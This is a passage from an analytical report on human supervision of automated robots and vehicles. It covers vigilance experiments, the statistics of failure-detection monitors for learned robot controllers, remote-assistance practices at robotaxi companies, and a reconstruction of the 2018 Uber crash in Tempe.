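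### Supervising vehicles and drones from a distance

Recent experiments on remote operation come closer to the forklift supervisor's work. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of helping automated vehicles past road works and varied how many requests the operator handled in parallel. It concluded that operators could handle several requests at once within certain limits. Participants were more satisfied when handling two requests at once than when handling one.

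The earlier queueing calculation assumed that a supervisor deals with one robot at a time. If a good interface lets her handle two requests together in little more time than one takes, she can serve more robots. But satisfaction is a poor guide to safety, and the researchers stress that their operators were alert and refreshed. The vehicles had also asked for help. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether someone busy with two vehicles would notice that a third was about to hit a pedestrian without asking for help.

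Researchers at Cranfield University tested a different aid, a vest that vibrates on the side where a hazard lies. The vest could plausibly help, since vibration and sound shortened takeover times in driving studies, and it can indicate a direction without adding another symbol to a crowded screen. But it can only signal hazards that the system has detected. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), eighteen people monitored a simulated car among eight other vehicles and a drone among fourteen others at three heights. They reported hazards but didn't control anything, so the experiment measured their awareness and workload but did not test whether they could have stopped a vehicle in time.

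In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), eighteen people drove a full-size vehicle remotely around an obstacle course, once with each of three displays. The researchers recorded lap time, collisions, and how accurately people stopped, parked and followed a reference path. Using a real vehicle is an advantage over a simulator, but the other cars were parked outside the course, and each participant's entire session lasted about 45 minutes. The test can show which display helps someone who is already driving, but a supervisor who has to work out what is happening after three uneventful hours has a different task.

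Delay on the radio link adds to all these times. Unlike a driver in a simulator, a remote supervisor sees the hazard late, and her command then takes time to reach the vehicle. The 0.2 seconds assumed in the earlier stopping example is short compared with a three-second human response, but if she steers the vehicle herself, the link delays every correction.

### Approving one request after another

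Putting the operator back in the loop keeps the robot from acting while she is inattentive, but it doesn't guarantee that she checks what she approves. At 600 approvals an hour, she makes a decision every six seconds. If one grasp in 10,000 is dangerous, she encounters one about every seventeen hours of work and could correctly approve every grasp in between without looking.

The closest evidence comes from outside robotics. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) used a simulated flight in which a computer located and identified targets. In one condition the pilot kept the final decision to release the weapon, and in another the computer handled the whole task. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the decision, and the researchers concluded that pilots should keep it. This suggests that having to decide helps people stay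 alert. The result doesn't show whether pilots check the computer's choice, because a pilot can respond quickly on the monitoring task and still fire at whatever target the computer proposes.

A 1965 vigilance experiment by Broadbent and Gregory resembles work at an approval screen, although the equipment was different. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and after each flash people had to say whether it was one of the slightly brighter flashes and whether they were sure. Their ability to tell the flashes apart didn't decline during the watch. Broadbent and Gregory thought people in such tasks become more reluctant to report a signal when in doubt.

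If the same happens on an approval screen, the operator still rejects a grasp when she clearly sees a hand, but approves more of the doubtful ones as her shift goes on. Her task is probably harder than spotting target flashes, though. Between one in seventeen and one in five flashes were targets, so people had a reason to keep looking. A dangerous grasp also has no fixed appearance, and rejecting a harmless one delays the warehouse's work.

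Giving the operator a choice between two grasps might keep her more involved, since she would have to compare them to answer. The meta-analysis supports keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may have to recover from a failure. But Endsley and Kaber found that performance was worse when people and the machine generated options together than when either did so alone. A warehouse that tries this should therefore measure whether the operator rejects more bad grasps, rather than treat extra clicks as evidence of more thought.

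### Testing the remedies

Of the remedies for declining vigilance, breaks have the best support. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call reduced or eliminated the decline. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed targets and slow responses. These results support frequent short breaks and rotation between tasks, provided that someone else watches the robot or it stops in the meantime. They come from watches of an hour or two, so they provide little evidence about the eighth hour of a night shift.

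Employers could also insert test events. For example, the warehouse might show the operator a recorded image of a hand in the bin while the arm is locked, then tell her whether she caught it. This would make targets more common and give her feedback, both of which improved detection in the laboratory. In the gauge experiments, people watched unpredictable automation more carefully, which is a reason to vary how often the tests appear. However, more frequent targets also led to more false alarms, so the arm would probably stop unnecessarily more often. The test images also have to look real, because the operator will learn to recognise them if their colour is even slightly different.

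Attention monitoring can more easily detect whether a person is present than whether she understands what she sees. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers defeat steering-wheel sensors by hanging objects on the wheel. A camera that tracks the eyes is harder to fool, but a person can look straight at a screen while thinking about something else. It is also unclear how much partial automation changes drivers' behaviour. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

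Some cars respond to an inattentive driver by switching off their automation, which gives control to someone who isn't ready for it. A robot can slow down or stop instead. But a warning that comes after several seconds of inattention is too late if a danger develops in one second. The safety driver in the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018, which a later section covers, had been looking away from the road.

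Better explanations should in theory help people notice failures sooner. The meta-analysis found no such effect from clear displays of what the automation was doing, but it had too few studies to rule one out. None of the eighteen experiments trained people by letting them experience the automation's first failure in advance. This training is worth testing on real robots, since drivers responded one second faster on their second takeover.

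Supervisors could also do some of the work manually. In the 1992 experiment with alternating control, people kept up their performance when they were given a task back every ten minutes. A warehouse could have its operator choose some grasps herself each hour. This would keep her familiar with awkward parcels, but it wouldn't teach her to spot a failure she has never seen.

### Students, simulators and rare failures

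Fourteen of the eighteen experiments in the meta-analysis used students as participants. Three others used experts, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and showed no systematic difference. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because three studies in different fields can easily miss an effect. An experienced supervisor may recognise the sound of a failing gripper before any alarm, but after seeing thousands of good grasps, she may also trust the arm more than a student who has watched it for twenty minutes.

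Only five of the 129 takeover studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality on average takeover times, but they grouped real cars with simulators that move, so this result can't show that simulators and real cars give the same times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that times from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. People in a simulator know that a crash won't hurt them and that the researchers have invited them because something is going to happen.

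Failures are much more frequent in experiments than in real use, and this problem is the hardest to fix for safety-critical robots. Participants in the gauge experiments had to catch between two and seven failures every ten minutes. A good robot may fail dangerously once in several months, and no laboratory can keep people watching for that long. The experiments therefore probably overestimate how many rare failures a supervisor would catch, although nobody can say by how much.

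Data from ordinary driving include rare failures and drivers who aren't expecting them, but are harder to interpret. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers often take over from partial automation without being asked, so there is no request from which to time their reaction. The researchers instead measured how long before the logged disengagement the driver first acted. This shows how the driver took control, but not how long the danger had been visible before the driver noticed it.

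## Tests of monitors that detect failure in learned controllers

A supervisor who can't watch every robot all the time needs an alert when a learned controller is failing. Ordinary fault detection doesn't provide this, because it checks for faults that engineers expected, such as an overheated motor. A learned controller can drop a parcel while every motor, sensor and processor works as designed, because it computed the wrong command from the camera image.

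Small errors can also build on each other. If the gripper ends up a centimetre to the left of where it went in the training data, the next image differs slightly from the training images, so the next command is slightly worse and the arm drifts further. Failures take many forms even in simple tasks. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows a single controller failing to put a square on a peg in six ways. For example, the square slipped out of the gripper early or late, or ended up tilted on the peg. Nobody can list every such failure in advance and write a check for each.

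A controller's own confidence is a poor indicator of failure. Some controllers build each action from tokens, which are entries in a fixed list, and compute a probability for each one. *SAFE* (2025) tested whether low probabilities indicate failure, using a real robot arm and 13 tasks. Its measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Four versions of token confidence scored between 46% and 59%. A token's probability is relative to the alternative commands and depends on how the network has interpreted the image. If the network has misidentified a hand as a parcel, it may assign a high probability to a dangerous grasp.

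### Unfamiliar, failing or dangerous

A monitor can be designed to detect unfamiliar input, a coming task failure or physical danger, and each can occur without the others. If the lamps in a warehouse are replaced, the images a robot arm receives become unfamiliar, but the arm may still complete its task. If a familiar parcel slips back into the bin, the task has failed but nobody is hurt. If the arm swings a parcel past a worker's face and then puts it on the conveyor, the task has succeeded even though the motion was dangerous.

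*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) shows that a robot can succeed in unfamiliar conditions and fail in familiar ones. In a simulated sorting task, the robot succeeded in 57% of runs after the researchers changed the size of the blocks and the position of the boxes. In a stacking task, it failed in 40% of runs without any such change. A monitor that reacts to everything unfamiliar would have raised many needless alarms in the sorting task and missed many failures in the stacking task.

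### How the monitors work

One kind of monitor measures how much the proposed actions differ among several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to disagree elsewhere. Xu and colleagues describe such ensembles as the long-standing default, but left them out of their tests because of the computation required and because a method that needs less computation had done better in earlier work. Another method that needs less computation makes small random changes to the image and measures how much a single network's actions vary. It can miss failures because a network can make the same mistake each time. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 49.6% for this method in simulation, about the same as chance.

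Other monitors measure the distance from known data. Comparing pixels would be useless, since a shadow changes thousands of them, so the monitor compares embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a network summarises an image. The simplest version stores embeddings from earlier runs and finds the nearest ones. Random network distillation avoids storing them:

1. An engineer creates a network $g$ with random weights and never trains it.
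2. She trains a second network $f$ to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on images from successful runs.
3. During operation, the monitor runs both networks on each new observation $O$ and computes the score $\lVert f(O) - g(O) \rVert$.

Because $f$ has learned to imitate $g$ only on familiar inputs, the difference usually grows when the input is unfamiliar.

A monitor can also check whether successive plans are consistent. Many controllers plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC samples many plans at each step and measures how much they have changed where they overlap. With 256 samples, STAC took 1.45 seconds per step in tests by Xu and colleagues, long enough for an arm moving at one metre per second to travel almost one and a half metres. Their own score, which measures how unlikely an observation is, took about 0.04 seconds.

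Differences between plans can be harmless, because a robot may have several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Römer and colleagues therefore measure whether the sampled plans form clear groups. They divide the space into cells, count the share $p_c$ of sampled gripper positions in each cell, and compute the entropy

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The entropy is 0 if all the plans lead to one cell, 1 if they split evenly between two, and 4 if they scatter evenly over sixteen. FIPER adds up the entropy and the random-network score separately over recent steps, and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high.

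Unlike these methods, the SAFE detector needs examples of failure. Its developers recorded the activity in the controller's last layer during successful and failed runs, then trained a small network to produce high scores for the failed ones. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues argue in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) that this partly teaches a detector to recognise failures that have already happened. They trained their own detector only on the steps before each failure. It improved early detection by about 30% over a version of SAFE on simulated tasks that required a skill absent from the training data, but did no better on new tasks that were more like the training tasks.

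A detector that reads a controller's internal features works only for that version of the controller. SAFE needed separate detectors for two separately trained versions of the same model, because their features differed. A company that retrains its controller therefore has to retrain and recalibrate the detector too, which isn't necessary with a Simplex monitor. The detector also depends on the controller's perception.

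An outside observer avoids this dependence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gives a vision-language model a video of the robot and asks it to reason about whether the task is progressing. This could catch a robot that keeps repeating a useless motion while its plans remain consistent. Römer and colleagues object that such observers are slow and react only once an error is visible. If the robot keeps moving while the model answers, the monitor can query the model often, but each answer describes a scene that has already changed. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may judge the videos better.

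### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of the scoring methods needs a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Researchers usually set it by conformal calibration. They collect $M$ successful runs, note the highest score in each, and choose the largest acceptable false-alarm rate $\delta$. The threshold $\gamma$ is then the $k$-th smallest of those highest scores, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

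and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a limit of 10%, $k$ is 46. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 in 51, or 9.8%. The argument holds for any scoring method, however bad.

The number of calibration runs determines how low a false-alarm limit a team can guarantee. With ten runs and a 10% limit, the threshold is the highest score. Ten runs can't support a 5% limit, because the threshold would have to be the eleventh-lowest score. Römer and colleagues had ten calibration runs for each of their real-robot tasks.

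The guarantee covers only false alarms during successful runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also holds only on average over the calibration sets a team might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Podolinsky and colleagues use a related method, Learn-then-Test, which calibrates on failed runs as well. It looks for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, limits false alarms and catches a minimum share of failures in time. If it can't find one, it returns none, and the buyer at least learns that the monitor isn't good enough.

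The guarantee also applies to a whole run, which is stricter than a limit on each step. Mahato and Ren set their threshold so that about 5% of individual steps would exceed it. In runs with unaltered images, their best detector's warnings were active 2.6% of the time, but each run had an average of 3.3 separate warnings. Some of these may have been justified, because the controller failed in 43 of 100 such runs. The same detector had a ROC-AUC of 97% on failed runs with part of the image blacked out, so a detector with a high ROC-AUC can still interrupt often. That score is optimistic because the test runs began from the same starting positions as the detector's training runs.

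### When conditions change

The calibration argument fails when new runs no longer resemble the calibration runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that the guarantee applies only to successful runs under the original conditions. Many thresholds vary during a run, and these are especially unreliable when conditions change. If the robot works more slowly, its fortieth step no longer corresponds to the fortieth step in the calibration runs.

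The SAFE researchers calibrated their monitor on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, and false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. Xu and colleagues tested monitors on a two-armed robot in unfamiliar conditions. The robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, with a blue spatula beside it, and wipe up a spill with a green towel after training on white and grey ones. With thresholds set under normal conditions, some monitors flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. The researchers suggest that these successes were often slow and jerky and might deserve to count as failures. Even if so, a supervisor would have had to respond to every alarm.

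Podolinsky and colleagues repeated their simulated experiment 14 times with different tasks or random seeds. On new tasks, the standard methods kept false alarms within the limit in at most 3 of the 14 repetitions. Learn-then-Test returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the repetitions. It kept false alarms within the limit in 40% to 86% of the rest, depending on the limit, but part of its advantage may come from returning no threshold in the hard cases.

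Another approach is to include changed conditions in the training and calibration data, although this can only cover changes that somebody has thought of. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate a SAFE detector. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards catching failures and penalises false alarms. On a real robot with one controller, the added data raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. With another controller, their detector scored 0.81, against 0.77 for always predicting failure.

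### Detection rates, false alarms and warning times

| Test | Runs | Failures detected | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, best score in each setting | 2,000 simulated, 50 real | Average of detection rate and share of successes left alone: 76% simulated, 74% real | Included in that average | On average, before a successful run would have ended |
| *SAFE*, real arm | 13 tasks, 60 runs each | ROC-AUC 87% on familiar tasks, 64% on new ones | Depends on the threshold | No average in seconds |
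| Römer and colleagues, sensitive threshold | 1,500 simulated, 40 real | 91% | 35% | After 30% of the maximum run length |
| Römer and colleagues, guaranteed threshold | The same | 72% | 16% | After 47% |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, real arm | 8 tasks | 48% on familiar tasks, 26% on new ones, at or before the failure | Averaged over rates from 0% to 40% | At or before the failure |

The figures for Xu and colleagues are optimistic because they use the best of several scoring methods in each setting, chosen after the results were known. Römer and colleagues got their 91% with a threshold that has no conformal guarantee. When they used the guaranteed threshold and raised an alarm if either of their two scores was high, they caught 98% of failures but also flagged 82% of successes.

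Podolinsky and colleagues report 26% on new real tasks, only six percentage points above what a monitor would score on the same measure by flagging runs at random as they began. Whether an alarm counted as "in time" depends on when the failure began, which the researchers used a Gemini model to estimate from video.

Warning times are the weakest part of this evidence. Most of these results give time as a fraction of a run, so they don't show whether a supervisor would have had ten seconds or half a second to respond. Some detectors also do well by measuring elapsed time. In LIBERO, a widely used simulation, a run ends when the robot succeeds but otherwise continues to the time limit, so a clock alone would separate failures from successes perfectly. SAFE corrected for this by comparing runs of the same task at the same length. Römer and colleagues found that monitors which add up scores over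 a whole run recognise failures mainly because failed runs last longer.

In one LIBERO test, the SAFE detector predicted 40% of failures after the first step. It was presumably responding to a difficult scene or task, since the arm had hardly moved. Such a warning could prompt the robot to ask for help before starting, but it doesn't show when something will go wrong. The interval between scores also matters for sudden dangers. In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulation, the controller planned every 0.4 seconds and the detector produced a score with each plan. An arm moving at a metre a second covers 40 centimetres between scores.

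### How many alarms are real

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and fails in 10 of them. Its monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. That gives 9.5 real alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only about 16% of the 59 alarms are real. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

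$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Most alarms are false because there are 99 times as many successes as failures. The next table shows the same calculation for Römer and colleagues' rates, assuming the rates would stay the same for a robot that seldom fails.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Share that are real | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 59 | 16% | 0.5 |
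| 95% | 1% | 19 | 49% | 0.5 |
| 91% | 35% | 356 | 2.6% | 0.9 |
| 72% | 16% | 166 | 4.3% | 2.8 |

The warehouse arm makes 600 grasps an hour, so the first monitor would produce about 35 alarms an hour, 30 of them false. If each alarm takes a minute to check, one arm would take up more than half of the operator's time, and two would produce more work than one person can do. After dozens of harmless alarms, she is likely to check less carefully, as people do when they supervise machines that rarely fail. If only one grasp in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, about one alarm in 530 concerns a dangerous grasp.

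This problem does not show up in most published tests because their robots fail so often. The SAFE researchers collected equal numbers of successes and failures for each real task. With that mix, 95% of the first monitor's alarms would be real. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of their detector's alarms should be real, but they also assume a robot that fails about as often as theirs did. A buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate per hour of normal work.

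Some alarms can be handled without a person. If the arm slows down for two seconds at each alarm, 59 alarms add about two minutes per 1,000 runs, which most warehouses could accept. A slower, more accurate check could then filter the alarms before they reach the operator. If it forwarded 95% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, the operator would see 14 alarms instead of 59, and about 65% would be real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same camera.

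### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also ask before it acts. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a language model plans the robot's next step from a spoken or written request. The method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction to narrow a list of possible steps. If one step remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help. For example, if told to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls, it should ask which one, because the wrong choice could damage the microwave or start a fire. A person is in the loop only for ambiguous requests, and the robot must be able to wait safely for an answer.

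KnowNo deals with uncertainty about what to do, but a gripper that is losing its hold on a knife needs a different trigger, which the newer detectors can supply. The SAFE researchers intend their alarm to end the run or have a person take over. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector also predicts the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp, so the robot could choose between stopping, trying again and calling a person. In one demonstration, a real arm was about to miss a mushroom. The system paused the controller and corrected the arm's position, and the arm then grasped the mushroom. The researchers showed only individual examples and did not measure how often such corrections work.

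### Learning from takeovers

When a person takes over, engineers can record what the robot sensed, what it was about to do and what she did instead, then retrain the controller on her corrections. This resembles DAgger, a method that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. They let a learned controller act, had an expert supply the right action for the situations it got into, added these examples to the training data and repeated the process. Ordinary demonstrations lack such examples because a skilled person rarely gets into the awkward positions that a learned controller does.

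Developers can also train the monitor on takeovers, using the seconds before each one as examples of a developing failure. But people intervene late, so some of the robot's bad actions before a takeover may be labeled as good. If the operator doesn't notice a failure, the whole run may be labeled a success.

A falling number of takeovers, which companies often cite as evidence of progress, can also mean that operators are missing more of the cases where the controller needs help. Suppose takeovers fall from 10 to 2 per 100 runs. Either the controller now needs help only twice, or it still needs help ten times and the operator misses eight of them. To find out which, somebody has to review a sample of the runs in which the operator didn't intervene. The SAFE tests can't show how the need for takeovers changes, because nobody intervened in the runs. Annotators watched the videos afterwards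 and marked when they would have stepped in.

### Task success and injury

The tests in the table measured task success, not the risk of injury. One of the SAFE tasks was to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. A run counted as a success if the robot completed the task, so the label doesn't show whether the blade passed close to anyone. A robot that ran out of time while moving slowly and safely counted as a failure. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a person pulled at the towel while the robot was folding it, and the researchers scored the folding. *VLA-Scope* (2026), a more recent detector, also predicts only the run's final outcome.

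To measure danger, researchers would have to label other events, such as contact with a person, excessive force, a dropped load or entry into a forbidden area. They could stage many of these safely with dummies and force sensors. A detector trained on such labels might work quite differently, because some successful runs include dangerous motions.

Xu and colleagues, Römer and colleagues, Podolinsky and colleagues and the SAFE researchers all tested research prototypes, and none of them claims that their prototype meets a performance level or qualifies as a safety function. Their samples are far too small to support such a claim. Römer and colleagues' 40 real runs included about 17 failures. Even if a monitor had caught all 17, its true miss rate could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate of no more than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 failures, all of them caught.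 A detector of this kind can reduce the number of failures, but until someone runs such tests, the scanner and the protective stop still have to protect people when it misses one.

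## Fleet records and accident investigations

In early 2026, seven companies that run self-driving cars or trucks told US Senator Edward Markey how their remote staff work, in reply to 14 questions he had sent each of them. None would say how often the vehicles need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) summarises the replies, which together are probably the fullest public record of human oversight in any robot fleet.

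### Who advises and who drives

Six of the seven companies say their staff advise the vehicle but don't drive it. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers a truck's request, it makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. The exception is Tesla, whose staff may drive a car directly once every other option has failed.

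| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way network delay | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | 7¾-hour shifts |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another, or direct it to a safe stop | 300 milliseconds to the person, 80 back | Not given |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds | Not given |
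| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Advise; a US team can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | About 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | Advise or suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst | Not given |

These jobs are both called "assistance", but they differ under Baum and Laux's test. May Mobility's staff approve manoeuvres that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. If the vehicle has to wait for that approval, they are in the loop for those manoeuvres, much like the technical supervisor in German law. A Waymo car keeps control while its request is open and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. Waymo's staff are therefore at most on the loop, and only until the request closes.

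Waymo says in its letter that its agents don't watch vehicles to see whether they need help, so nobody can correct a car that misinterprets a scene without requesting help. Waymo accepts this because it doesn't intend remote advice to prevent collisions in real time. That is realistic given how far a vehicle travels while a remote supervisor reacts, but it leaves collision avoidance entirely to the software.

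All seven companies say that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's report casts doubt on this, citing US accident investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist about to enter it, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it sent because its software was uncertain.

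Markey's report leaves two questions unanswered. One is whether the worker held a US driving licence, since about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with local licences. The other is whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), further reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses led federal regulators to examine whether the company's software fix had worked.

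### Vehicles per person and response times

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The ratio is rough because some of the cars are parked or charging. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, whose work Waymo says includes coordinating with emergency services and managing the aftermath of collisions.

Human Progress, a website that documents improvements in living standards, concludes that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. The staffing figures don't show whether this is true. The cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each agent-hour covers about 340 miles. If agents spend half their time on requests that take ten seconds each, they answer one every two miles. If they spend only a twentieth of their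 time on them, they answer one every 19 miles. Both rates are consistent with what Waymo has disclosed, and neither includes requests that the cars resolve before an agent answers.

Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed this. An inspector can easily check a fixed ratio, but it doesn't prevent queues when many vehicles request help at once. Zoox addresses queues more directly. It tracks how busy its staff are and, when they are overloaded, brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of available robotaxis.

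Waymo says that a car waits "a matter of seconds" on average for advice. This includes the time the agent needs to review the scene, which matters far more than the network delays that Markey's report emphasises. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels 45 centimetres in the extra tenth of a second that it takes to communicate with an agent in the Philippines, and 22 metres during a five-second wait. None of the seven companies gave the longest time a vehicle had waited for a person.

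Network delay matters more when a person drives remotely. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, yet Tesla gave no figure for its delay. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the companies appear to decide for themselves how much delay is a safety risk. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), he asked the US road safety regulator to investigate and planned legislation on delay, staff qualifications and reporting.

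Working conditions also vary. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, which is consistent with the laboratory evidence on attention. Aurora's 12-hour shifts are far longer than any those experiments tested, although answering requests is less monotonous than watching a screen.

### What counts as an intervention

Suppose a fleet's cars send 100 requests for help in a day and resolve 80 before anyone answers. In the other 20, a person confirms the car's plan 12 times and changes it 8 times. Nobody drives a car remotely. Depending on how it defines an intervention, the company could truthfully report 100, 20, 8 or none. Markey asked for the number of sessions and the share that changed the vehicle's plan, which would have removed much of this ambiguity.

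Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, and that this share has since fallen to about 6%. Its cars have probably become better at avoiding obstacles, but the share would also have fallen if other kinds of requests had multiplied. The change therefore doesn't show how often the cars need help overall.

Safety drivers and staff on the road complicate the count further. California's testing rules define a disengagement, roughly, as the end of autonomous driving because the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety, so remote advice that leaves the car in autonomous mode doesn't count. A count of remote sessions would also miss people who follow the car in another vehicle. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* describes a report that Tesla had people do this after announcing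 rides with no safety monitor in the car.

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, was more open. In November 2023 it told CNBC that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles, that each remote worker served 15 to 20 cars, and that the cars received help for 2% to 4% of their driving time. These figures are consistent, since 17 cars that each need help 3% of the time would occupy one worker about half the time. They don't show how many sessions prevented a mistake.

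Waymo defends withholding such numbers by arguing that raw request counts reveal little about how well its cars drive. May Mobility argues that companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead. Both also treat the numbers as commercial secrets. According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told reporters that disclosure would show how far away truly autonomous vehicles are. Raw counts can mislead, as the companies say, but common definitions would solve that problem, and companies could give the figures to a regulator confidentially.

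Comparable records for other robots are even harder to find. Starship Technologies has said that its pavement delivery robots drive themselves 99% of the time. The remaining 1% of a ten-hour day is six minutes, which could be one long rescue or 72 road crossings of five seconds each. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reported in 2025 on a deployment at a BMW plant and gave zero interventions per shift as a target, not as a recorded result. 1X has remote staff operate its household humanoid, NEO, for chores the robot can't yet do. There seems to be no public series of intervention counts for warehouse arms.

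### Tempe, March 2018

Accident investigators can obtain records that companies don't publish. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat.

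| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Not yet detected | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | 44 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | The car continued |
| 5.2 | 45 | An unknown object, standing still | The car continued |
| 4.2 | 45 | A vehicle, standing still | The car continued |
| 3.9 | 45 | A vehicle travelling along the next lane | The car continued |
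| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | The car planned to slow for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | 45 | A bicycle, standing still | The car continued |
| 2.5 | 45 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | The car continued |
| 1.5 | 44 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software suppressed braking for one second |
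| About 1 | 43 | The same | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | 41 | The same | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The same | The operator turned the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It then treated her as a stationary object that had just appeared, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to assign her a direction, it predicted that she would travel along the road, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

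A second rule, "action suppression", kept the car from braking for the first second after the software detected the danger. Uber had added it because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the system checked the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her. Judging by the takeover times in the driving studies, an alert then would probably have come too late.

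When the second ended, the software could apply its strongest permitted braking only if that would avoid the collision completely. Braking that hard would not have avoided it, so the software planned a gentle slowdown. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car 22 metres from Herzberg when the suppression began. Braking immediately at the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 17 miles an hour. But Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour.

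The suppression of braking, the limit on its build-up and the loss of tracking history were explicit design rules, whatever other parts of the software Uber had trained from data. A reviewer could have found these rules without running the car. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before impact. This suggests that the sensor data were good enough for earlier braking, though it is easier to make software handle a crash when developers already know its details.

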